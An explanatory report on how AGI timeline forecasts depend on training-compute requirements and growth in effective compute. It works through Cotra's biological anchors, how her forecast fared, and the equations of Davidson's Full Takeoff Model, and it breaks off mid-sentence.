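# How AGI timelines depend on compute requirements, and which model settings avoid an intelligence explosion

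## The basic quantities: training compute, effective compute and research output

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could readily perform almost all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Some forecasters predict when it will arrive by estimating how much computing it would take to train such a system and how fast the computing available to AI developers is growing, then finding the year when the available computing reaches the required amount. Newer models of this kind also have to account for AI systems doing part of the work of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, a forecast that extends past trends may predict AGI too late.

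Two questions follow. The first is how far the predicted date of AGI moves when the estimated computing requirement changes. The second is which model settings give smooth progress, and which give a burst, once AI contributes to AI research. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, addressed both with an early formal model, the Full Takeoff Model, written for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value in 2020) to AI that could automate all of them. The research institute Epoch AI points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that both answers depend heavily on the pace of software improvement.

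### Compute and efficiency

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that a developer uses to train a system. It differs from FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

Developers also learn to do more with each FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving that compute doubles the efficiency. Its simplest example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text had fallen by a factor of 700, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

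Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, relative to some base year. In an example from Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's framework, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. With that tenfold gain, a developer who trained one system on 10^24 FLOP in 2020 and another on 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would have increased physical compute 100-fold and effective compute 1,000-fold, to 10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms. The same conversion applies to the training requirement, which is the FLOP needed to train AGI with the algorithms of a stated base year. If AGI needs 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, 10^29 physical FLOP would be enough with algorithms ten times as efficient.

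The rate at which efficiency rises is much less certain than this arithmetic suggests. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, which compound over three years to 27-fold and 216,000-fold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that at 3-fold a year, a training job that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later. The estimates differ partly because researchers count different things. In those that Cunningham and colleagues collect, 3-fold a year refers to pretraining alone (the long initial phase in which a model learns to predict text), while figures for the whole process of building a system range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold.

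The method used to measure algorithmic progress also matters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two methods, which measure either the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed capability or the rise in capability at a fixed amount of compute. The first gives a ratio of FLOP that can be used directly in calculating effective compute. The second can be converted into FLOP only by specifying how capability depends on compute.

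A deeper problem is that the multiplication assumes a better algorithm helps small and large training runs by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate had put the gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. They removed key innovations of the period one at a time from small training runs and could account for less than a tenfold gain. From the wider literature, they estimated that innovations they did not test added another factor of less than 10, for a total of under 100-fold at small scale. In further experiments, they traced much of the gap between this total and the earlier estimate to scale, so they express the gain as a function of the compute used instead of a single number for each year.

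The appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper illustrates the consequence with an extreme case. In it, capability equals training compute T times efficiency A, but raising A above T adds nothing. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000, because there is too little compute to exploit the better algorithm. If real algorithms behaved anything like this, even a very large automated research staff with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop producing more capable systems.

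Cunningham and colleagues accept that the simple product does not fit the past, but they give a reason why the pattern may not continue. Developers may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected ever larger runs. If their compute were fixed, they would have reason to look for different algorithms. Nobody has observed a frontier developer working with fixed compute, so effective compute is best treated as a convenient approximation that becomes less reliable the more software progress outpaces hardware progress.

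### From research effort to progress

The idea that AI could drive its own improvement goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. This conclusion requires each machine to build a better successor, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good left this requirement implicit.

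Good's argument leaves out how hard the next improvement is. A machine twice as good at research will still make slower progress if the next advance is three times as hard. Cunningham and colleagues object on these grounds that even full automation may not lead to an explosion, either because ideas become harder to find or because some other input runs short.

Most of the quantitative models put that tug-of-war into one equation, which they take from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 work on innovation:

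$$\dot{A} = \delta\, L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

A is the level of technology, here usually the efficiency of AI software. The dotted A is research output, the amount by which technology improves per unit of time. L is research effort, and δ is a constant that measures how productive each unit of effort is.

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how strongly output responds to more simultaneous effort. It is an elasticity, the percentage change in output when effort rises by 1%. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. When λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. At λ = 0.5, doubling their number speeds up progress by only 41%, and doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

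The exponent β (beta) governs how fast improvements get harder to find. Its effect is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta\, \frac{L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

With β = 1 and constant effort, every doubling of technology halves the growth rate. To keep growth steady, effort has to rise along with technology, and each doubling of A calls for β/λ doublings of L. The inverse of that fraction, λ/β, is the returns to research, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At λ = 0.5 and β = 1, r is 0.5, and one doubling of effort buys half a doubling of efficiency. (Ord uses the same letter for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β.)

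When people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. When AI does the research, better software adds research effort, so L rises with A. Under full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

### Combining two inputs

Research effort is rarely one thing. People contribute, AI systems contribute, and both need computers on which to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues combine all of these into a single quantity before feeding it into the law of motion. A common tool for combining inputs is the constant-elasticity production function. For two inputs of equal weight, say labour X₁ and experimental compute X₂, it reads:

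$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}X_1^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}X_2^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. At exactly σ = 1 the formula turns into the square root of X₁ times X₂. Start with one unit of each input, which gives an output of one. Now let automation multiply labour while compute stays where it was:

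| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour | Highest output any amount of labour can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

When σ is near zero, the scarcer input sets the output, as with drivers and lorries. When σ is above 1, plentiful labour can largely replace the missing compute. For any σ below 1 there is a ceiling on output, but its height depends heavily on σ. Automation can at most double output at 0.5, but could raise it up to 512-fold at 0.9. Showing that two inputs are complements (economists' word for σ below 1) therefore settles little without saying how strongly.

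### Shapes of growth

These equations produce curves that are easiest to tell apart on a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor. Exponential growth, such as technology doubling every year indefinitely, is a straight line. Fading growth keeps rising but bends towards the horizontal, because each doubling takes longer than the last. Accelerating growth bends upward. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years, so the curve approaches a vertical line at the two-year mark. S-shaped growth bends upward for a while, then levels off.

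Cunningham and colleagues sort the first three by asking how much research output changes when technology rises by 1%, counting every feedback loop and holding outside inputs such as human labour and training compute fixed. Growth fades if output rises by less than 1%, is exponential if it rises by exactly 1%, and accelerates if it rises by more.

The S-shape occurs only if that response changes along the way. One possible cause is a low ceiling on efficiency. Software that already runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency can improve only twofold. Another possible cause is that AI can improve only one of two necessary processes in a training run. If their costs add up, the other process accounts for nearly all of the total as the first one's cost approaches zero, and what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt" stalls. Chan and colleagues argue that r must eventually drop below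 1 because computation has physical limits. If so, every accelerating curve is the lower part of an S, and the dispute is about how steep and how high the S gets.

Ord sketches one such path in more detail. It starts as a straight line at the pace of human research, bends upward as AI takes over the work, becomes a steeper straight line at machine pace, and then levels off.

The shape also depends on what the vertical axis measures. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale. Elo is the logarithm of an underlying measure of playing strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially on that measure. A claim that AI progress is accelerating therefore means little without a stated measure.

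All four curves are continuous, so "smooth" must mean more than that. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Davidson's forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is barely higher than its neighbour. Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

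Progress is smooth in the strict sense if the growth rate never rises once AI joins the research, which leaves only the fading and exponential curves. A looser sense also allows a mild, brief acceleration, such as a growth rate that doubles for a year or two and then falls back. Smooth progress in either sense can still be fast. Ord points out that AI might run the human-only trajectory ten times faster without changing its shape, and society would then face a decade of progress every year.

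### What counts as an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. At ten times today's pace, for example, a year of progress would take about five weeks. The definition has no exact threshold, and they acknowledge that making it precise requires future work.

Cunningham and colleagues use the term to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case in which AI can keep progress accelerating without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. With λ and β constant and research fully automated, any acceleration leads to infinity in finite time, so the two coincide, which is probably why people often confuse them. Ord shows that they differ under other equations, some of which give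 growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity at a particular date. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A model that reaches infinity at some date must have stopped describing the world by then.

Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an explosion in their sense, at least for one driven by software alone. This is plausible if the acceleration need not last. The growth rate has to rise for some period to go from today's pace to ten times that pace on fixed outside inputs, and Cunningham and colleagues allow for acceleration that later stops. Acceleration is clearly not sufficient, because growth would be accelerating even if its rate rose by only 1% a year, and the rate would then take about seventy years to double.

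Chan and colleagues' definition is more useful for comparing forecasts because it describes something that could happen and that people would notice. The rest of this report uses "intelligence explosion" in their sense and "self-sustaining acceleration" in Cunningham and colleagues' sense, and writes out "growth to infinity in finite time" in full.

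## How a compute requirement becomes an arrival date

Turning a training requirement into a date takes a single division. Suppose the largest training run today uses effective compute C₀, AGI needs R, and effective compute grows by the same factor g every year. Then:

$$\text{years to AGI} = \frac{\log_{10}(R/C_0)}{\log_{10} g}$$

The numerator is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) still needed, and the denominator is the number gained each year. R and C₀ both have to be measured in FLOP with the algorithms of the same base year.

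If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it gains 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so each extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays AGI by 2.5 years. At 12-fold a year, the delay is about 0.9 years. If a forecaster lowers the requirement by four orders of magnitude, for example from 10^36 FLOP to 10^32, the forecast arrival date moves ten years earlier at the slower rate and less than four years earlier at the faster one. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally used growth of roughly 2.5-fold in 2023, and John Crox used 12-fold when he updated the model in 2025.

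At a given growth rate, an error of one order of magnitude in the compute requirement shifts the arrival date by the same number of years however far away AGI is. An error in the growth rate shifts the date more the further away AGI is. If compute must grow by two orders of magnitude, AGI is five years away at 2.5-fold annual growth and about two years away at 12-fold. If it must grow by twelve orders of magnitude, AGI is 30 years away at the slower rate and 11 years away at the faster one.

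### When budgets stop growing

The formula assumes constant growth, which is unlikely to last. Davidson splits effective compute into software quality, FLOP per dollar, and the dollars a developer spends on the largest training run. These three factors multiply, so their growth in orders of magnitude adds up. Spending growth is the most certain to slow, because a training budget cannot become larger than the economy.

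Suppose spending contributes a factor of 2.5 to the 12-fold annual growth in effective compute, which is about what Crox assumed. Once budgets level off, effective compute grows only 4.8-fold a year, and each order of magnitude takes 1.5 years instead of 0.9. If AGI requires six more orders of magnitude, it arrives in 5.6 years with continued 12-fold growth, or in 7 years if budgets level off after three.

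In Davidson's own calculation, growth in effective compute slows for a related reason. At first, developers can give the largest training run a growing share of the world's AI chips, and effective compute rises by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Once that share can no longer rise, growth drops to about 0.4 orders a year, so each order takes 2.5 years instead of 1.4. Developers therefore reach a requirement that falls before such a slowdown much sooner than one just beyond it.

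Estimates of when the slowdown will start are rough. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the likely start about four years out, around 2029. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a significant chance that growth will slow in the near future and lists chip production, investment, recruiting and energy as possible limits.

### Cotra's biological anchors

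Forecasters can extrapolate growth rates from data, but because nobody has trained AGI, they have to estimate its compute requirement another way. For decades, they usually based that estimate on the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg compared computers with the number of operations a brain performs each second. According to AI Futures Project, Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Legg settled on the late 2020s. AI Futures Project thinks the method has a surprisingly good track record, but that seems too favorable given that Moravec moved his date by thirty years.

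Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) changed the comparison from running a brain to training one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy had asked Cotra, a senior researcher there, when human-level AI would arrive. Her report, usually known as Bio Anchors, became the model for later forecasts of this kind. She warned that the draft might contain errors.

Her target was "transformative AI", meaning a single model that, running in many copies, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. This is not quite the same as AGI. She estimated the year in which a project could afford to train such a model, so any delay in building it would push its arrival past that year.

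Cotra took the brain as proof that some amount of computation can produce general intelligence. "The computation that trained the brain" could mean several things, so she used six versions, which Epoch AI explains. The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is the computation all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, assuming about 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

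The other four anchors start from the brain's computing speed. Cotra assumed that the model would need about as many FLOP per "subjective second" as a brain uses, where a subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. Multiplying this by the number of subjective seconds of training gives the compute requirement. The number of seconds depends on how many parameters the model has (the values that training adjusts), because larger models need more data. It also depends on the effective horizon length, which is roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has improved it. This is about a second's worth of text for a model learning to predict the next word, but it could be years' worth of data for a model learning to run a company.

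| Anchor | Assumption | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training matches one human upbringing | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like speed, horizon from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, as many parameters as the genome has bytes, horizon of years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like speed, horizon from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
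| Long horizon | Brain-like speed, horizon from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Training matches all of neural evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Every anchor is much too low | – | 10% |

The median compute requirements span thirteen orders of magnitude. Covering that range would take 33 years at 2.5-fold annual growth and 12 years at 12-fold, if growth that fast could last that long. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

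Some of the numbers also depend a good deal on judgement. Cotra's figures for the brain first put the lifetime anchor at about 10^27 FLOP, which she thought far too low. Engineers rarely match the efficiency of nature, and a requirement that low would have made it quite likely that a training run the size of AlphaStar's, which produced a system for playing a video game, could already yield transformative AI. She raised the anchor to 10^28 FLOP and gave it little weight.

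To work out when a project could afford the training, Cotra projected three trends from 2025 to 2100:

- Algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, up to a ceiling that differs between anchors.
- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on the largest run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

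While all three trends continue, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. Once spending reaches its ceiling, each tenfold increase takes about four years, ignoring GDP growth. If hardware prices also stop falling, each tenfold increase takes about eight years.

Cotra combined the anchors into one probability distribution over FLOP, using the weights in the table. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of that distribution that a project could afford by then. This probability was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and too low for late ones, because researchers would probably find other routes by then.

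The formula at the start of this section nearly reproduces Cotra's median. GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Counting from the top of the table, the cumulative weight passes 50% at the medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The gap is 11.5 orders of magnitude. At 2.5-fold growth a year, closing it takes 29 years, which gives 2049. The close match is partly luck, since Cotra expected faster growth before 2025 and slower growth once the ceilings took effect.

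### How the forecast fared

In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. One reason was that she had lowered her threshold from AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does to AI that could automate most AI research. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how many FLOP a dollar bought in 2020. By the arithmetic above, correcting that alone brings the date forward by about 2.5 years at her original growth rates.

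Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened, using Crox's check of the older models against Epoch AI data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, the product of a 3.6-fold rise in physical compute and a 3.0-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency. The post finds that both were close on spending and chip prices, and attributes most of the error to algorithmic efficiency, which they had expected to rise only 1.3-fold a year.

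Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that matching AlexNet, a 2012 system, took 44 times fewer FLOP by 2019, a halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system that nobody has built. Later work suggested instead that efficiency had improved faster on hard tasks at the frontier. Astral Codex Ten explains that researchers had already found most of the easy gains on tasks like AlexNet's.

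Rerunning the simple division with different growth rates gives a rough idea of how much each correction matters. All four rows start from GPT-3 in 2020 and keep the requirement at 3 × 10^34 FLOP:

| Growth rates | Effective compute per year | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates from 2025 on | 2.5-fold | 2049 |
| The same, but algorithms improve 3-fold | 5.6-fold | 2035 |
| The same, but physical compute grows 3.6-fold | 4.8-fold | 2037 |
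| Both corrections | 10.8-fold | 2031 |

Correcting physical compute moves the date almost as far as correcting algorithms. Astral Codex Ten is more forgiving of Cotra's physical compute forecast, probably because she expected spending to grow quickly until 2025 and slow down afterwards. Her projection was close for the first five years, but developers then kept increasing their spending. When Crox updated only the growth rates in Davidson's model, using Epoch AI's figures, the date moved less, with full automation coming forward from 2040 to late 2034. He reached about 2030 only by also cutting the requirement from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, because he judged that AI could already automate a small share of AI research.

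Current estimates of growth in physical compute agree fairly well. Astral Codex Ten's comparison uses 3.6-fold a year, and Epoch AI's published trends show training compute growing 4- to 5-fold a year. Such trends can still be misleading. Epoch AI found that an influential OpenAI analysis had overstated the growth of training compute, and that the trend may already have been breaking when OpenAI published the analysis.

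Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a 3-fold gain a year. If physical compute also grows 4-fold a year, effective compute grows 12-fold, and each order of magnitude takes 0.9 years. The highest estimate cited in *The Closing Window* is 60-fold, which raises the total to 240-fold and cuts the time to 0.4 years. Closing a gap of ten orders of magnitude would take more than nine years at the lower rate and about four at the higher one.

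But a higher estimate of past progress also implies that developers have already used more effective compute without reaching AGI, so it doesn't simply bring AGI closer. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since 2020, the largest training runs of 2026 would use about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. This is above the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor, yet no change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed so far. At 240-fold a year, the largest runs would already exceed 10^37 FLOP, the median for long horizons. If the highest estimates of algorithmic progress are right, then either AGI needs far more compute than most of Cotra's anchors suggest, or the measured gains contribute little to reaching AGI.

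The retrospective tests the growth rates much better than it tests the requirement. It still shows a mistake in how Cotra handled uncertainty. She spread the requirement over many orders of magnitude but used single values for important growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research concluded that this made the model overconfident, and he correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

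### Can one number stand for the requirement?

Everything so far assumes that R exists. In Davidson's version of this assumption, experts in 2020 could have trained AGI with some amount of compute and about two to five years to experiment with it. Better algorithms then only reduce the amount needed. If AGI depends on an idea that nobody had in 2020, no amount of compute would have been enough. The requirement would be infinite until someone had the idea and would then suddenly become finite, which a smooth curve of effective compute cannot represent. Davidson's model also leaves out data and training environments, although a shortage of either could delay a developer with plenty of chips.

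The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Bio Anchors partly because he expected a paradigm change that nobody could express as a gain in efficiency. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such change had come by 2026 and that the relation between compute and performance had mostly held. In an older argument for the same view, Epoch AI notes that many of the methods behind modern AI date back decades and only became competitive once researchers had enough compute. Both are good evidence that more compute has kept improving AI, but neither shows that it will keep doing so all the way to AGI.

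Yudkowsky's doubts did not make him expect AGI later than Cotra did. He argued that if the existing approach would take until the 2050s, people would probably find a better one first. Karnofsky, who defends the method, reasons similarly in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard but still finds Bio Anchors useful, because training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force route to AGI and any cleverer route would get there sooner. The date when such training becomes affordable is therefore a soft upper limit. This argument holds only if brute force would eventually succeed, so it does not answer the objection that R may be infinite.

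It also works only if the comparison with brains gives a high enough number, and there are reasons to doubt that. The evolution anchor may be too low to serve as an upper bound, because it counts only what nervous systems computed, and a developer who wanted to rerun evolution would also have to simulate the animals' environment. Engineers might also find a way of learning more efficient than the brain's, so the true requirement could fall below the lifetime anchor.

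David Schneider-Joseph raised a different problem, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra assumed that AI would be about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, drawing on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. But she treats the result as the requirement for 2020 algorithms and reduces it for later progress. If the true base year were 2015 or 2025, the requirement would be off by 2.4 orders of magnitude at the 3-fold annual gain in efficiency. This may be the most damaging criticism of the anchors, because it applies however accurately Cotra estimated the brain's computing power.

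Astral Codex Ten defends the anchors by noting that their extremes cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the median. The median therefore does not depend on the extreme anchors, but this is not evidence that the remaining anchor is right.

Cotra's horizon measures how long it takes to get useful feedback during training, which is different from how long a task takes people. Astral Codex Ten confuses the two when it also rules out the short-horizon anchor because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds or even hours. A model that learned from short feedback may still be able to do long tasks. The anchor puts the requirement at 10^32 FLOP, which the largest runs would not reach until about 2029 on the 10.7-fold trend.

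AI Futures Project sets the requirement without reference to the brain, by extrapolating how AI systems' scores on coding tasks improve as effective compute grows. This bases the number on existing systems, but the forecaster has to decide which score would amount to full automation.

The requirement is harder to define because a system also uses compute while it works. Since about 2024, developers have improved results considerably by letting models reason longer before they answer. Redwood Research doubts that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, was built on a substantially better pretrained model, and takes this as some evidence that OpenAI saw more to gain from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) than from further pretraining. If extra thinking time can make up for a smaller training run, many combinations of training and running compute could produce AGI, and R depends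 on how much a user will pay for each task.

According to Astral Codex Ten, this change is too small to matter much in a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude. Cost also limits how far thinking time can replace training, because a developer pays for training once but for thinking time on every task, and beyond some point it is cheaper to hire a person. Davidson models running compute directly, letting developers use enormous amounts of it to reach full automation sooner. Partly for that reason, his median date for AGI is 2043, ten years earlier than the one he gives for Bio Anchors, although he uses the same distribution of training requirements.

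## How the Full Takeoff Model lets AI speed up its own development

Much of that ten-year difference arises because AI that falls well short of AGI can still do some of the work of designing chips and algorithms, and can earn money that pays for larger training runs. A simple threshold leaves out both effects, but Davidson included them in an economic growth model in which AI takes over tasks gradually. Epoch AI wrote the model's code, ran its simulations and built a website where readers can change the settings, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

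### One time step

Each step begins with the effective compute of the largest training run, E, which is again the product of software efficiency S, FLOP per dollar H and dollars spent D:

$$E = S \times H \times D$$

E determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can perform. To automate those tasks, developers also need enough compute to run AI in place of everyone who does them, but this is rarely the obstacle. A training run of 10^36 FLOP that lasts four months uses about 10^29 FLOP per second. Davidson estimates that running one AGI takes about 10^16 FLOP per second, so the same computers could run roughly 10 trillion copies.

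The model then divides the world's people, machines and computers between producing goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each activity has its own constant-elasticity production function. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists the inputs as capital, labour, effective compute, a level of automation, and total factor productivity (how much output the same inputs yield). In simplified form, the three functions are:

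$$Y_{goods} = Z_1\left[\alpha_1 K_1^{\theta_1} + (1-\alpha_1)N_1^{\theta_1}\right]^{1/\theta_1}$$

$$Y_{hard} = Z_2\left[\alpha_2 K_2^{\theta_2} + (1-\alpha_2)N_2^{\theta_2}\right]^{1/\theta_2}$$

$$Y_{soft} = Z_3\left[\alpha_3 X^{\theta_3} + (1-\alpha_3)N_3^{\theta_3}\right]^{1/\theta_3}$$

Z is total factor productivity, K is machines and equipment, and N is cognitive work. In software research, physical compute for running experiments, X, takes the place of machines. The weight α sets how much the physical input matters, and θ sets how easily cognitive work can replace it. Cognitive work is in turn a combination of many tasks:

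$$N = \left[\sum_i w_i\,(L_i + q_i C_i)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here w is the weight of a task, L is the number of people doing it, C is the effective compute running AI on it, and q converts that compute into an equivalent number of workers. C is zero for any task that AI cannot yet perform. The default value of ρ is −0.5, giving an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds, so abundant AI labour on some tasks only partly makes up for scarce human labour on the others.

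Physical inputs limit output even after AI can do all the cognitive work. With θ below zero and a fixed stock of machines, unlimited cognitive work can multiply output by at most α^(1/θ). Davidson sets this limit at about 6-fold for goods and 100-fold for hardware research, and calls these numbers a wild guess.

At the end of the step, the outputs change the conditions for the next one. Production of goods and services pays for new capital and larger training runs. If automation raises economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, for example, growth in training budgets rises by four percentage points as well. Research output raises H and S:

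$$\frac{\dot H}{H} = 5.2\,\frac{Y_{hard}}{Q_{hard}}, \qquad \frac{\dot S}{S} = 1.25\,\frac{Y_{soft}}{Q_{soft}}$$

Q is all the research input accumulated so far. These equations restate Jones's law of motion with λ = 1, and the constants 5.2 and 1.25 are the returns to research, r. If this year's hardware research equals 5% of all earlier hardware research, FLOP per dollar grows by 26%. To allow for duplicated work, the model can raise each year's input to the power λ before adding it to the total.

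The hardware constant has better evidence than the software one. The longer *Takeoff speeds report* by Davidson compares chip performance with spending on semiconductor research. Each doubling of cumulative spending came with about seven doublings of FLOP per dollar between 1970 and 2008, but little more than four between 2008 and 2018. Davidson uses 5.2, the figure for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, and lets it fall towards zero as chips approach physical limits.

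For software, he had to estimate research input from the number of people publishing in a few subfields of machine learning. He also assumed that efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, a 1.3-fold annual gain, although most measurements gave a doubling time of one to two years. His assumed gain proved far too low. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a later update of the model, puts the gain between 2022 and 2024 at about tenfold.

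| Parameter | Default value |
|---|---|
| Training requirement for 100% of cognitive tasks | 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms |
| Effective FLOP gap | 10,000 |
| Compute to run one AGI | 10^16 FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms |
| Returns to hardware research | 5.2 |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 |
| Substitution between cognitive tasks, ρ | −0.5 |
| Share of tasks at which investment speeds up | 6% |

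*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of Davidson's work, objects to multiplying software by hardware because the gain from better algorithms depends on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues also found. It cites experiments comparing transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design. The compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer grows as the 1.18th power of the transformer's compute. A developer who measured the transformer's advantage at 10^24 FLOP and applied it at 10^36 would therefore underestimate it by a factor of about 150. With three such advances, the error would be a factor of several million, and the default model would be too slow.

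### From effective compute to a share of tasks

The model needs a training requirement for every level of automation, but Davidson directly estimates only two. He puts the requirement at 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks, and at 10^32 FLOP for AI that can perform 20% of them. The ratio between the two, here 10,000, is the effective FLOP gap. He interpolates the requirements for shares in between, as he explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*.

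The model's code does this by taking the seventh root of the gap, which is about 3.7 at the default, and dividing the requirement for AGI by powers of that number:

| Share of tasks | Divide the AGI requirement by | Result at default settings (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10^36 |
| 50% | root^4 | 5 × 10^33 |
| 20% | root^7 | 10^32 |
| 10% | root^8.5 | 1.4 × 10^31 |
| 5% | root^9.5 | 4 × 10^30 |
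| Just above 0% | root^10.5 | 10^30 |

Raising the share of tasks automated from 5% to 20% takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more effective compute, while raising it from 50% to 100% takes 2.3. Each tenfold increase in effective compute therefore automates a larger share of tasks than the one before, which contributes to the burst near the end.

The formula also makes the compute requirement for the easiest tasks depend on the requirement for the hardest ones, for no good reason. Suppose a forecaster decides that AGI needs 10^39 FLOP but still thinks 10^32 is enough for 20% of tasks. The gap between these two requirements widens to seven orders of magnitude, which lowers the requirement for 5% of tasks from 4 × 10^30 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Easy tasks are then automated sooner in the model, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about them.

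### Why partial automation brings AGI forward

Suppose AI takes over a share x of the tasks in some field of research. People can move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets 1/(1 − x) times as many workers. If AI does its own tasks just as well as people did, output rises by that factor. If AI labour on the automated tasks becomes unlimited, output rises by a further factor that depends on ρ:

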